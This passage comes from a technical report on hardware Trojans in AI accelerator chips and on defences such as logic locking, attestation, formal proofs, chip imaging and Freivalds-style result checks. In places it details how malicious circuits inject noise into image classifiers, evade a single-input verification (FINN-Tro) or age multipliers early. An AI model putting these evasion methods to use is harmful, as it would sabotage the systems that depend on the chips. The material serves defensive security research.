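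Locking is mainly meant to stop a foundry from selling extra copies of a chip, which don't work without the key. It may also hinder Trojans, because a good trigger relies on signals that are rarely active together, and a foundry that doesn't know the circuit's true function will find those signals harder to identify.

An attacker who has the locked design and a working chip can often recover the key. The attacker uses software to find an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs, then feeds that input to the working chip. The chip's output rules out at least one of the two keys, and usually many others. Newer kinds of locking are designed so that each output rules out very few keys. A foundry may have no working chip to query during the first production run, so locking should protect that run better than later ones.

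Logic locking gives even weaker protection against noise injection. An attacker only needs to understand the path from memory to the first layer, and large memories and wide data paths are easy to recognise no matter how many gates the designer has locked.

### Provenance records and signed firmware

A provenance record lists a product's components, who made each one and who has handled it since. Serial numbers or cryptographic identities can tie the record to individual chips. The record helps against counterfeits and swapped parts, and investigators can use it to find other products that contain a suspect block. It does not stop a malicious supplier, because the record would be accurate even if that supplier had inserted malicious logic.

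Firmware signing is meant to stop outsiders from installing their own code. The manufacturer signs a cryptographic hash of each release with a private key. The device holds the matching public key and won't start firmware with an invalid signature. Old releases keep their valid signatures even after someone finds a flaw in them, so the device also needs to store the lowest version it may accept.

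Signatures don't protect against a malicious signer, someone who steals the signing key, or a flaw in the signed code. They also protect only the code that the device checks. If the accelerator verifies its firmware but the host loads an unsigned driver, an attacker can add noise in the driver.

### What attestation proves

A hardware root of trust is a small, protected part of a chip that holds a secret key and runs first when the device starts. It can refuse to start unsigned code. It can also attest to the device's firmware, much as SGX attests to an enclave. Each piece of software goes into a running fingerprint before it runs:

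new fingerprint = H(old fingerprint ‖ H(next piece of software)).

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value that changes unpredictably when the data changes. The symbol ‖ joins two values end to end. The person checking the device sends it a random number. The root of trust signs that number together with the final fingerprint, so nobody can reuse an old report.

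This lets the host refuse to send images to an unknown accelerator or one with altered firmware, a protection that an enclave on the host's processor does not provide by itself. It would catch a swapped chip that lacks a genuine key, and modified accelerator firmware if the fingerprint covers it.

Attestation would not catch a Trojan in the circuit, because it proves the chip's identity and firmware, and neither is evidence that the circuits match the design. If a manufacturer makes two chips, one clean and one with malicious logic in its fetching unit, both have genuine keys and start the same firmware, so both produce the same fingerprint and pass. The fingerprint depends on the software the chip loads, but the function g that the chip computes also depends on its gates.

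A root of trust can itself be vulnerable. Amgain and colleagues mention Thrangrycat, a flaw in Cisco's network equipment that became public in 2019. Cisco built part of its root of trust with a reconfigurable chip, and an intruder with root access could reconfigure the chip to disable the check on startup code.

### What governments require

Official rules mostly cover where a chip comes from and how its owner looks after it. The clearest example is the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed rule from the body that writes US federal purchasing regulations. Its stated reason is that adversaries have many opportunities to put "hardware backdoors, malicious firmware, and malicious software" into a semiconductor during production, and that the risks become much harder to find and deal with once the chip is in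 a product.

But the rule addresses only where chips come from. From December 23, 2027, it would bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain companies. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) lists three, all Chinese: the chipmaker SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their suppliers and certify the result. The suggested methods are searching websites, using supply-chain research tools and asking suppliers. A contractor that later discovered a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it, although the law allows up to 60 days.

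For critical systems, the ban would also prevent an agency from buying, for example, a ground station that controls a drone containing a banned chip. Agencies could keep equipment they already own, and commercial products without an alternative source would be exempt until December 23, 2028. The public could comment on the proposal until April 20, 2026.

The rule would keep out a Trojan that one of the three companies inserted. It would not stop a Trojan from an American design team or a Taiwanese foundry, and it would exclude a clean chip from SMIC. This may still be reasonable policy, because an agency can check a supplier's name much more easily than a billion transistors, but compliance doesn't show whether a chip's circuits are clean.

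Other American measures have similar limits. Defence purchasing rules require large contractors to have a system for detecting counterfeit parts, but a chip that its real maker has tampered with is not a counterfeit. Export controls restrict who may receive powerful chips. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST published SP 800-234, which adapts 60 existing security controls to high-performance computers that run AI, according to Cyber Security News. The guidance is for the computers' operators, who have little means of checking the chips themselves. The Trusted Foundry programme directly addresses malicious changes to circuits, but it does so by vetting companies.

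The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to covering the circuit itself because it applies to hardware as well as software. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must protect data and programs against unauthorised changes and choose other companies' components carefully. An accelerator that secretly altered images would presumably violate these requirements. But manufacturers may assess most products themselves, and the law doesn't require anyone to search a chip for malicious logic.

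The act also excludes cars, which have their own safety legislation. Under UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the EU and many other countries, a car maker must show how it manages cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes unauthorised electronic hardware added to a vehicle. This covers a device on the camera cable fairly well, but a Trojan inside an authorised chip is covered only by the general duty to manage supplier risks.

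The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to deal with adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model fail. Noise that a chip adds after receiving the input doesn't fit that description, although the act's broader requirement of resilience against manipulation might cover it.

Governments also subsidize domestic chip factories. Warnecke and colleagues link the European Chips Act and the American CHIPS and Science Act to the difficulty of verifying that a chip contains only the logic in its design. Domestic production gives a government more power to inspect factories and prosecute saboteurs, but subsidizing a factory doesn't ensure that anyone inspects it.

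Unlike most of the other measures, the Chinese regulator's questioning of Nvidia concerned suspected backdoors in a specific accelerator. The regulator relied on laws covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and demanded an explanation and documents. The G7 countries have produced guidance on inventories of AI systems, which Cyber Security News describes as having seven parts, including models, data sets and infrastructure. Such an inventory can record which accelerator a system uses, but it can't show whether that accelerator is free of malicious logic.

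| Stage | Main measures | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-block supplier | Access to source code, provenance records | The supplier may refuse access, and a correct record can name a malicious supplier |
| Design team | Code review, a record of every change | The company itself may be malicious |
| Design and compiler tools | Signed tools, comparison with a second tool | Both tools may share a tampered component, and a signature doesn't rule out a malicious vendor |
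| Foundry | Trusted foundry, split manufacturing, logic locking | A Trojan may already be in the design, and an accelerator's data paths are easy to recognise |
| Packaging and integration | Provenance records, attestation, authenticated memory | A genuine chip with a Trojan passes all three |
| Firmware and drivers | Signed firmware, attestation | Flaws in signed code, stolen keys, and host software that nobody checks |
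| Field updates | Signed updates, protection against old versions | A malicious or compromised signer, and noise that arrives as data |

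## Can testing find a malicious circuit in a chip?

Testing can find many malicious circuits, but only if the tester has a trusted reference for comparison. Before manufacture, engineers can examine the design, either as RTL code or as the logic gates that software generates from it. After manufacture, they have only the chip. Islam and colleagues note that tests on a finished chip run at full speed but let engineers observe little of what happens inside it.

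### Why random tests miss the trigger

The most common check before manufacture is simulation. Software works out every signal in the design, one clock cycle at a time, and engineers compare the outputs with the ones they expect. A test can expose a Trojan only if it sets off the trigger. If each test does so with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N tests all miss it is

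(1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose a trigger needs the right value on each of 32 signals, and each signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Then p is 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion, and 100,000 tests have a 0.002% chance of setting it off even once.

| Signals in the trigger | Chance that 100,000 tests set it off | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 78% | 196,000 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 50 million |
| 32 | 0.002% | 13 billion |
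| 64 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ % | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |

Ahmed and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 accelerator on a reconfigurable chip, where it processed 1,995 images per second. At that speed, 13 billion tests would take about 75 days, and the tests for the 64-signal trigger would take about 880 million years. Running the same tests in simulation would take far longer.

These figures assume that every test has the same chance of success. If a Trojan counts images and acts only after the billionth, p is zero for every test before that. The tester also has to notice the effect. Injected noise leaves some labels unchanged, so comparing the scores is more reliable than comparing only the labels.

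### A check that used one image

FINN-Tro, the Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues described in September 2026, hides a counter in the code that the FINN compiler generates for the network's last layer. The counter starts the attack at the fifth input, so the Trojan does not need a rare trigger. FINN's own check resets the circuit after a single input, so the counter never reaches five during the check.

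The team then ran the altered accelerators on a physical board.

| Change to the scores | When it acts | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raises class 3 | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raises class 3 | From the fifth image onward | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swaps two classes | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swaps two classes | From the fifth image onward | 74.74% | 68.97% |
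| Lowers class 3 | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lowers class 3 | From the fifth image onward | 84.33% | 78.84% |

This version classified nearly every digit as a 3, and its accuracy of 10.12% is about what a chip would get by always giving that answer.

Running five inputs in a row without a reset would have exposed the Trojan. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could require more inputs, so the run should be much longer. A million images would take about eight minutes on the board at the CIFAR-10 network's speed, so the board suits this test better than the simulator.

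The check should also compare all ten scores. Lowering the score of class 3 changes the label only when the answer would otherwise have been 3, so a tester who compares only labels would miss most of the altered results. FINN's last block passes on only the winning class, so engineers would have to read the scores before they reach that block.

They could also generate the code again with a copy of the compiler from a different source and compare the two versions line by line. The counter and the extra arithmetic should stand out, provided the second copy is clean. The size of the circuit is a less obvious clue. The Trojan added up to 6.7% more lookup tables to the digit network and 2.5% to the CIFAR-10 network, but an engineer without a clean version wouldn't know how many tables to expect.

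### Proving what can reach the first layer

Formal methods replace sampling with proof. An equivalence checker takes two descriptions of a circuit and either proves that they give the same outputs for every possible input or finds an input for which they differ. Engineers use this to compare RTL code with the gates that software generated from it, so it can catch a Trojan that a tampered design tool added. If the Trojan is already in the RTL code, both descriptions contain it and the check passes. The tester then needs a golden reference, a version known to be clean. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* that there often isn't one.

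In formal property checking, an engineer writes a rule the design must obey, and a solver searches all the modelled behaviour for a violation. Information-flow tracking, a related method, marks data from one place and checks whether it can influence another. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) reports that property checking exposed faulty access to registers and that flow tracking found a path from an encryption unit's sensitive registers to a place that software could read.

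With noise injection, the worry is about what gets into the calculation, not what leaks out. The basic rule would be:

While the first layer runs, every number that reaches a multiplier comes from the declared input buffer or the declared weight buffer.

A flow tracker could mark all the other memories on the chip and look for a path from any of them to the multipliers. A noise pattern hidden in read-only memory would need such a path, and the tracker could find that path without setting off the trigger.

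The rule is still too weak, because malicious fetching logic could write the noise into the declared input buffer. The multipliers would then get their numbers from the right place, but the numbers would be wrong. A stronger rule ties each number to one pixel of the frame in main memory:

number at the multiplier for pixel (w, h, c) = value in memory at the address of pixel (w, h, c).

Convolution also lets an attacker bypass the multipliers by adding the noise's contribution directly to the first layer's sums. Engineers therefore need a similar rule for the accumulator, which should receive only products and the model's own constants. Designs that rescale pixels on the chip need an exception. If a chip subtracts an average image from every frame, it already has a legitimate path for a stored pattern, so engineers have to specify exactly what that pattern may contain.

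None of these rules would stop the attack Sadi and colleagues simulated, because the noise was already in main memory when the accelerator fetched the frame.

Whoever runs the proof needs the RTL code for everything between external memory and the accumulator. The company that designed the accelerator has it, but a company that licensed an encrypted block may not, and a customer with a finished chip almost never does. Anyone can examine the design NVIDIA published, but a proof about it would not cover a change a foundry made later. Nobody seems to have published a test of such rules against noise injection.

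*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) notes that proofs also require a lot of resources on large blocks, and that engineers must write and maintain a thorough set of rules. A Trojan that breaks none of the rules goes undetected. When a rule does fail, engineers may still have to search a large part of the circuit for the cause.

### Comparing a design with itself

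Duque Antón and colleagues found a way to do without both the golden reference and the list of rules. Many accelerators should give the same answer to the same input, no matter what they processed earlier. The method sets two copies of the suspect design side by side and gives them identical inputs, but lets the solver choose a different starting state for each copy. It then tries to prove that they behave alike:

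If inputs₁ = inputs₂ at time t, then signals₁(k) = signals₂(k) at time t + k, for k = 1, 2, …, n.

Here signals(k) are the stored values and outputs that the inputs first affect after k clock cycles. A Trojan that triggers after a billion images is no harder to find than one that triggers after five, because the solver can start one copy with the counter about to fire and the other with the counter at zero, and the two copies will differ.

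The method found all 28 sequential Trojans in the accelerators in Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known Trojans. Each proof took between one and three seconds. In one circuit, a counter that ran independently of the inputs eventually flipped the last bit of the encrypted output. The method raised only two false alarms, both in the designs for RSA encryption.

The method should therefore catch the counters in FINN-Tro. It would miss a trigger that responds only to the current picture, because both copies receive that picture and produce the same wrong output. Duque Antón and colleagues left out three Trojans of this kind. The method would also miss noise that is always on, although ordinary tests should reveal it easily.

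All 28 Trojans were in encryption circuits, which are much smaller than most AI accelerators. Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*, tried a similar consistency check on NVIDIA's open design, whose large version has about 16 million gates. A check of the whole design had not finished after 12 hours. They then split the design into 89 parts and checked those separately, which exposed 11 bugs in an average of 1.2 minutes each. A stricter version of the check finished on only 21 of the 46 parts it applied to.

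These were accidental bugs, and the team left security problems to future work. They also translated NVIDIA's hardware code into ordinary C by hand, which removed the parallel operation and overlapping steps of the real circuit. A Trojan that depended on those could be missing from the C version. The result shows that consistency checks can handle an accelerator of realistic size, but it doesn't yet show that they would find a Trojan in one.

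### Measuring a chip against a clean one

After a chip is made, a tester can measure its power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions and compare them with those of a golden chip running the same inputs. Even a dormant Trojan draws a little current, and its trigger logic may switch whenever the signals it depends on change. The tester doesn't need the source design or the input that activates the Trojan.

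The main obstacle is process variation, the normal differences between chips made from the same design. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) simulates it in a typical way. The threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on, has a nominal value of 0.45 volts and a standard deviation of 0.02 volts. A transistor with a lower threshold is faster and leaks more current, so two clean chips never have quite the same power use or timing.

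For illustration, suppose power use varies by 5% between clean chips and a Trojan adds 0.1%. Measuring one chip repeatedly reduces the measurement error but leaves the variation between chips. The tester could compare the average of n suspect chips with the average of n clean ones, which has an uncertainty of

5% · √(2/n).

Reducing that to half the Trojan's effect would take 20,000 chips of each kind. Testers can do much better by comparing regions of the same chip, because those regions share some of the variation.

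*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the usual detection limit at Trojans 0.01% to 0.1% the size of the design. That figure is old, but it gives a sense of scale. Warnecke and colleagues' weight-swapping Trojan would be above the limit, while HAMLOCK's circuit could be below it in a large accelerator. Storing a 74 KB noise pattern would take roughly 600,000 transistors, which is 0.01% of a chip with six billion, and the memory would use very little power when the chip isn't reading it.

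A Trojan doesn't have to increase an accelerator's total power use. Ahmed and colleagues list the power use of 12 altered accelerators, and 10 of them used slightly less than the clean version. The largest difference in either direction was 11 milliwatts, or 0.5%. Design software arranges a circuit differently after any change to its code, and the new arrangement can probably change power use by more than a small Trojan adds.

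Finding a golden chip is also difficult. If the Trojan was in the design, every chip has it. If a foundry added it, the tester can estimate normal power use from the clean design, but the estimate has errors. Taking a few chips apart to confirm they are clean provides a better reference, as long as the foundry treated the whole batch alike.

### Photographing the circuit

Taking a chip apart can also be the test itself. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips with their layouts. To stand in for changes to the chips, one team secretly added four logic cells to each layout and replaced six others. A logic cell is a ready-made group of transistors that performs a simple operation. In total, 40 of 3.4 million cells differed.

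The other team milled and etched the silicon away from the back of each chip, then photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software aligned the images with the layout and compared them cell by cell. The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells, and raised 517 false alarms. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells on the smallest chip.

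The three missed changes were all replaced cells on the chip with the finest structures. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures with a new method that uses the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The table covers only the replaced cells.

| Chip generation | Imaging time | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
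|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nanometres | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nanometres | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nanometres | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because it misidentified bright spots in the chip's images as vias. The older method did well on that chip, so Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both.

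A skilled attacker might still succeed against a method with a perfect score on these changes, because the first team picked the replaced cells at random, whereas an attacker could pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues gave each pair of cells a similarity score, the share of their vias that match, so two cells that match in 12 of 16 vias score 0.75. Five pairs of cells with different functions scored 1 in the 28-nanometre chip, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

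To show what this allows, they designed, but did not manufacture, a small processor in which swapping two such cells gives every program the highest level of access. Their remedy is to leave the nine cell types in the five matching pairs out of the design. An attacker can still insert one of these cells, but it will no longer look like the cell it replaces. For the 28-nanometre processor, this increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%.

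Lookalike cells are not much use for adding noise directly, because that requires adding cells for a memory to store the pattern and logic to deliver it. Puschner and colleagues' software found every added cell, so imaging has a good chance of catching a foundry that adds noise-injecting hardware. A foundry could instead swap two cells to disable the host's protection and let malware inject the noise.

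Neither method helps if the layout was malicious from the start, because the pictures would match it. Both studies assume a clean layout.

Chip size is a serious practical problem because imaging is slow. The team took 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the size of the biggest AI accelerators. AI chips also have finer structures than any of the four chips tested. The average similarity between cells rose from 0.35–0.37 in the three older generations to 0.50 at 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue.

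Because the process destroys the chip, a buyer can examine only a sample. If a foundry altered 1% of its output and the buyer took apart ten chips, the chance of finding no altered chips would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with cheaper measures, such as authenticated layout files and a record of every change, and adding imaging only for products that justify the cost.

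Designers can also try to leave no room for a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which 23 designers in four teams defended layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

### A Trojan with no extra parts

The attack that Heidary and Joardar simulated adds nothing to the chip and has no trigger. It makes the multipliers wear out early. Multipliers consist largely of full adders, small circuits that add three bits:

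sum = A XOR B XOR C.

The order of the inputs makes no difference to the result, so an attacker can swap the wires for B and C without changing any answer. But the swap changes how much strain each transistor is under. In the kind of ageing they studied, a transistor wears while its input is 0, and its threshold voltage slowly rises:

threshold after time t = nominal threshold ± process variation + wear(t).

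A transistor switches more slowly as its threshold voltage rises. An attacker can choose which wires to swap and so concentrate the wear on the transistors that already limit the multiplier's speed.

Chipmakers set the clock slightly slower than necessary to allow for ageing. Heidary and Joardar assumed a margin large enough for four years of natural wear. The altered multipliers use up this margin sooner, and some of their results then arrive too late. After four simulated years with every adder rewired, 16% of all possible input pairs could give a wrong product in an 8-bit multiplier, and 35% could in a 16-bit multiplier.

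The paper's headline figure is an accuracy loss of up to 64% over four years, though the largest drop in its detailed results is 62 percentage points. Image networks lost 51% on average and transformers 14%. Accuracy hardly changed at first because the delay was still within the safety margin. All of these results come from simulations of 22-nanometre technology, and nobody has built such a chip or observed one failing.

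Most of the checks in this section would pass the altered design. An equivalence checker would correctly report that the two versions compute the same function. Simulation would produce no wrong answers, flow tracking would show no new source of data, and there would be no extra gates to draw power. Puschner and colleagues' images show the cells but not the wires between them.

Comparing the wiring with a trusted design would reveal the swaps, but only if someone else added them after that design was finished. If the supplier's block already contained them, engineers could simulate its ageing before manufacture, as Heidary and Joardar did. They could also run a few finished chips at high temperature and voltage to speed up the wear. If errors appear in use and disappear when the operator lowers the clock speed, late results are the likely cause.

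The attacker can't choose the errors, so this attack can sabotage a chip but can't inject a particular noise pattern. It does show that a chip can start giving wrong answers even if its circuit's logic has been proved correct.

### What AI tools add

Some detectors treat a circuit as a network of gates and wires and learn from examples which parts resemble a Trojan. Duque Antón and colleagues accept that machine learning works even on large designs, but point out that it can't guarantee a design is free of Trojans. False alarms can also leave engineers with a lot to inspect. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the gates in a design with 16 million, they would have 16,000 gates to examine.

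Language models can help engineers prepare tests and formal proofs. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools that identify what needs protection, list possible threats, and write tests and formal rules. The researchers stress that engineers should trust the tools' output only when simulation or formal proof supports it.

In their own case study, they ran an automated system of this kind on the part of NVIDIA's open accelerator design that passes settings from the host to the rest of the accelerator. The system found that requests carry no information about who sent them, and it wrote tests to check whether the block would accept them anyway. Of 31 requests, 30 reached other parts of the accelerator, and the system flagged all 30 as violations. The remaining one went to an unused address.

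The 30 out of 31 figure counts how often the system confirmed one known gap. It is not a detection rate, because there was no Trojan to find. Hasan and colleagues say the gap makes a product with this design vulnerable only if an untrusted program can reach the block. The finding is still relevant to noise injection because the tests included the unit that fetches data for convolutions. A program that could change that unit's settings might be able to redirect it to an altered image without any malicious circuit.

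*VeriChat* (2026) comes closer to Trojan detection. It describes an assistant that helps a user with no knowledge of the design find a Trojan in an encryption block from an outside supplier. When the block receives three particular bytes in sequence, it leaks the secret key through a status light. Random bytes would match the sequence about once in 17 million attempts, so reading the code is much more likely to find the Trojan than random testing. But this was a single demonstration on a small block, and the bytes were DE, AD and BE, which would make many reviewers suspicious because they are the start of a well-known programmers' joke.

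For noise injection, a language model could be most useful for drafting the rules about what may reach the first layer, while a solver handles the proof. The solver would catch a design that breaks these rules, but it would not detect that a rule was missing. If the rules covered the multipliers but not the accumulator, the proof could succeed on a design that adds the noise in the accumulator.

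## Can an accelerator's results be checked without trusting it?

An owner can check what an accelerator computed without knowing whether the chip contains malicious logic. The owner doesn't have to find the trigger, because some of the chip's numbers are wrong as soon as noise injection starts. The check also works whether a supplier, a design tool or a foundry inserted the malicious logic. But it can't detect that logic until the attack begins.

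The checker needs a clean copy of the image, genuine weights and a processor that the attacker doesn't control. The host can run the check if the accelerator is the only malicious component, but not if malware has root access to the host, as in the simulation by Sadi and colleagues.

### What the noise leaves behind

For a clean image x and filters F, the first layer should return F * x. If the chip adds noise v, it returns F * (x + v), and the difference is

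F * (x + v) − F * x = F * v.

In the earlier example with a picture one pixel wide, the clean outputs 31 and 32 became 30 and 33, so the differences were −1 and 1. Applying the filter (2, 3) to the noise 1, −1, 1 gives the same differences: 2·1 + 3·(−1) = −1 and 2·(−1) + 3·1 = 1.

The result does not depend on the image x, so a fixed noise pattern leaves the same difference on every frame it affects. This helps an investigator distinguish it from transient electrical faults, which would usually leave a different one each time. The difference may also reveal the noise, because in VGG-16 each window of 27 pixel values feeds 64 sums, which gives 64 equations for 27 unknown noise values.

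Noise must alter the first layer's results to change the label. If an attacker chose noise that made F * v zero, the second layer would receive exactly the same numbers as for a clean image, and the label couldn't change.

### Recomputing the first layer

The simplest check is for the host to run the first layer itself and compare its results with the accelerator's. For VGG-16, this adds 0.6% to the network's arithmetic, or 2.6 billion multiply-accumulates per second for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

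The host can save work by checking only a random sample of frames. Suppose the noise is on for a share q of frames and the host independently checks a share s. The chance that N frames include at least one that is both attacked and checked is

1 − (1 − qs)ᴺ.

The table applies this formula to an attack on one frame in 1,000. The last column covers an attacker who turns the noise on for three seconds (90 frames in a row) while a car crosses a junction.

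| Share of frames checked | Time until a 95% chance of catching occasional noise | Chance of catching a three-second burst |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 seconds | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 17 minutes | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.8 hours | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28 hours | 9% |

Sampling works well against an attack that lasts for days, but it catches a single attacked frame only with probability s. Even then, the alarm may come after the car has acted. To prevent the first wrong decision, the host has to check every frame and withhold each answer until its check is done.

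Checking part of every frame takes much less computation. Universal noise covers the whole image, so it should change most of the 3.2 million numbers in VGG-16's first-layer output, and recomputing one of them takes only 27 multiply-accumulates. If at least half have changed, 20 randomly chosen outputs would all look normal about once in a million frames. If an attacker limited the noise to 1% of the picture, the host would need to check about 300 outputs, using 8,100 multiply-accumulates, for a 95% chance of catching it.

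The host must choose which frames and outputs to check after the accelerator has written its results. If the chip had access to the choice in advance, it could compute those outputs correctly and alter the rest.

A fully malicious accelerator could still write clean results to memory for the host and pass noisy ones to its second layer. The host can prevent this by supplying the checked results to the second layer itself. But then the chip can't run the whole network unattended, which Tesla's chip does.

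### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Freivalds described a way to check a matrix product with much less work than computing it. A convolution becomes a matrix product AB if each row of A holds the pixels in one window and each column of B holds one filter. The accelerator returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether

C r = A(B r).

Suppose the matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose that the chip returns 51 instead of 50.

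| r | A(B r) | C r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

The check misses the error for two of the four vectors. For larger matrices, suppose D = C − AB has a non-zero entry d in column j. The entry of D r in the same row is d · rⱼ plus terms that don't depend on rⱼ, so at most one of the two values of rⱼ can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds.

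For two n by n matrices, one round takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. With n = 4,096, one round takes about 1,365 times fewer multiplications than the product, and 20 rounds take about 68 times fewer. Drawing the entries of r from a larger set S of numbers lowers the error bound to 1/|S| per round, so fewer rounds are needed.

For VGG-16's first layer, the check combines the 64 filters into one using random coefficients and applies it to the clean image. It then combines the chip's 64 outputs at each position using the same coefficients and compares the two results. This takes about 4.6 million multiplications, 19 times fewer than recomputing the layer. Unlike a test of a few outputs, the check has at least a 50% chance of detecting a change to any single output.

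The secrecy of r matters more than the secrecy of the sample. If the chip had r = (1, 1) in advance, it could return (44, 49) as the second row and pass the check, because 44 + 49 = 93. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore specifies that the checker freezes the claimed product before drawing r.

*Maverick* (2026) points out that the basic check takes as much work as the multiplication itself when B is a single column, as when a language model generates one token for one user. Processing many requests together or preparing part of the check in advance restores the saving.

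In practice the check also takes longer than its operation count suggests, because GPUs are less efficient at the narrow multiplications it needs. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) measured ten rounds of the check on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. For matrices of size 4,096, the check took 8.1% as long as the multiplication, compared with 0.7% by operation count. At 32,768 it took 0.48% as long. Veit ran the check on the same chip as the multiplication, which is fine for finding software bugs. But a compromised chip could falsify both, so against a Trojan the check has to run elsewhere.

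### Checksums

Engineers have used a similar test to detect accidental faults since Huang and Abraham introduced it in 1984. It replaces the random vector r with a vector of ones, so the checker compares the row sums of C with those expected from A and B. *FT-Transformer* (2025) adds two checksum rows and two checksum columns to each product, and notes that deep-learning systems often use checksums because of their low overhead.

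Checksums built into an accelerator may miss injected noise. Suppose the noise changes the first row of A from (1, 2) to (2, 2). The chip correctly multiplies this altered matrix by B and gets a first row of (24, 28), which sums to 52. A checksum computed from the chip's own copy of A also gives 52, so the result passes. A checksum computed from the clean copy gives 41, which reveals the change. Freivalds' check has the same limitation, so the checker must use a copy of the image that never passed through the suspect hardware.

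Malicious logic can also choose errors that cancel in every sum, because the vector of ones is public. Faults produce such errors only by chance, so a fixed vector works better for detecting faults than for detecting attacks.

Rounding also complicates the test. With whole numbers, both sides match exactly when the chip works correctly. Floating-point numbers keep only a limited number of digits, so the two sides differ slightly even on a perfect chip, and the checker needs a threshold for how much difference to accept. The classical formula for this threshold requires Ku to be at most 0.01, where K is the number of products in each sum and u measures the rounding error. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, notes that with K = 4,096, Ku is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but about 32 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI.

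Khosla instead set the threshold from measurements of 20,000 correct multiplications, aiming for one false alarm in a million. The checksum then caught 76% of single flips in the bits that set a number's scale, but it missed flips in the least significant bits in all 600 tests. These tests altered at most four bits of a product. Noise that changes most of the first layer's outputs should be easier to detect, provided the checksum uses the clean image.

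### Slalom

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, extended Freivalds' check to an entire network. A program in an SGX enclave, the protected memory region described earlier, hands the large multiplications to an untrusted GPU and does everything else itself. For each layer, the enclave

1. sends the layer's input to the GPU,
2. checks the GPU's answer with Freivalds' method,
3. applies ReLU or another non-linear step, and
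4. uses the result as the next layer's input.

The non-linear steps made up only about 1.5% of VGG-16's computation on a single processor core. Since the enclave holds every layer's input, the GPU can't send it one set of numbers and use another.

Slalom uses whole numbers, so the check needs no tolerance for rounding. Converting the networks cost less than 0.5% in accuracy. The enclave also prepares part of the check in advance. It draws a secret vector s, computes W s from the layer's fixed weights W, and stores both. For an input x and a claimed output y, it then only has to test whether

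y · s = x · (W s).

This test takes one multiplication for each input and output value, so it saves work even for a single image. With two such tests per layer and about a million possible values for each entry of s, a wrong result has about a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing at one layer. For a network of 50 layers, the total chance that the enclave accepts a wrong result is less than one in 22 billion.

Slalom ran VGG-16 up to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone. The speedup was smaller, 3.6 to 6.4 times, for MobileNet, a network designed to need little computation. Slalom was still much slower than using the GPU without checking its results, which was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave alone. The enclave and the GPU also exchanged over 50 MB of data for each image that VGG-16 classified.

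An optional privacy feature has an interesting side effect. The enclave adds a random mask m to each layer's input and later subtracts the mask's precomputed contribution. The GPU never receives the real picture, so a Trojan can't use something in the scene as its trigger. A counter would still work, and the noise would survive the unmasking:

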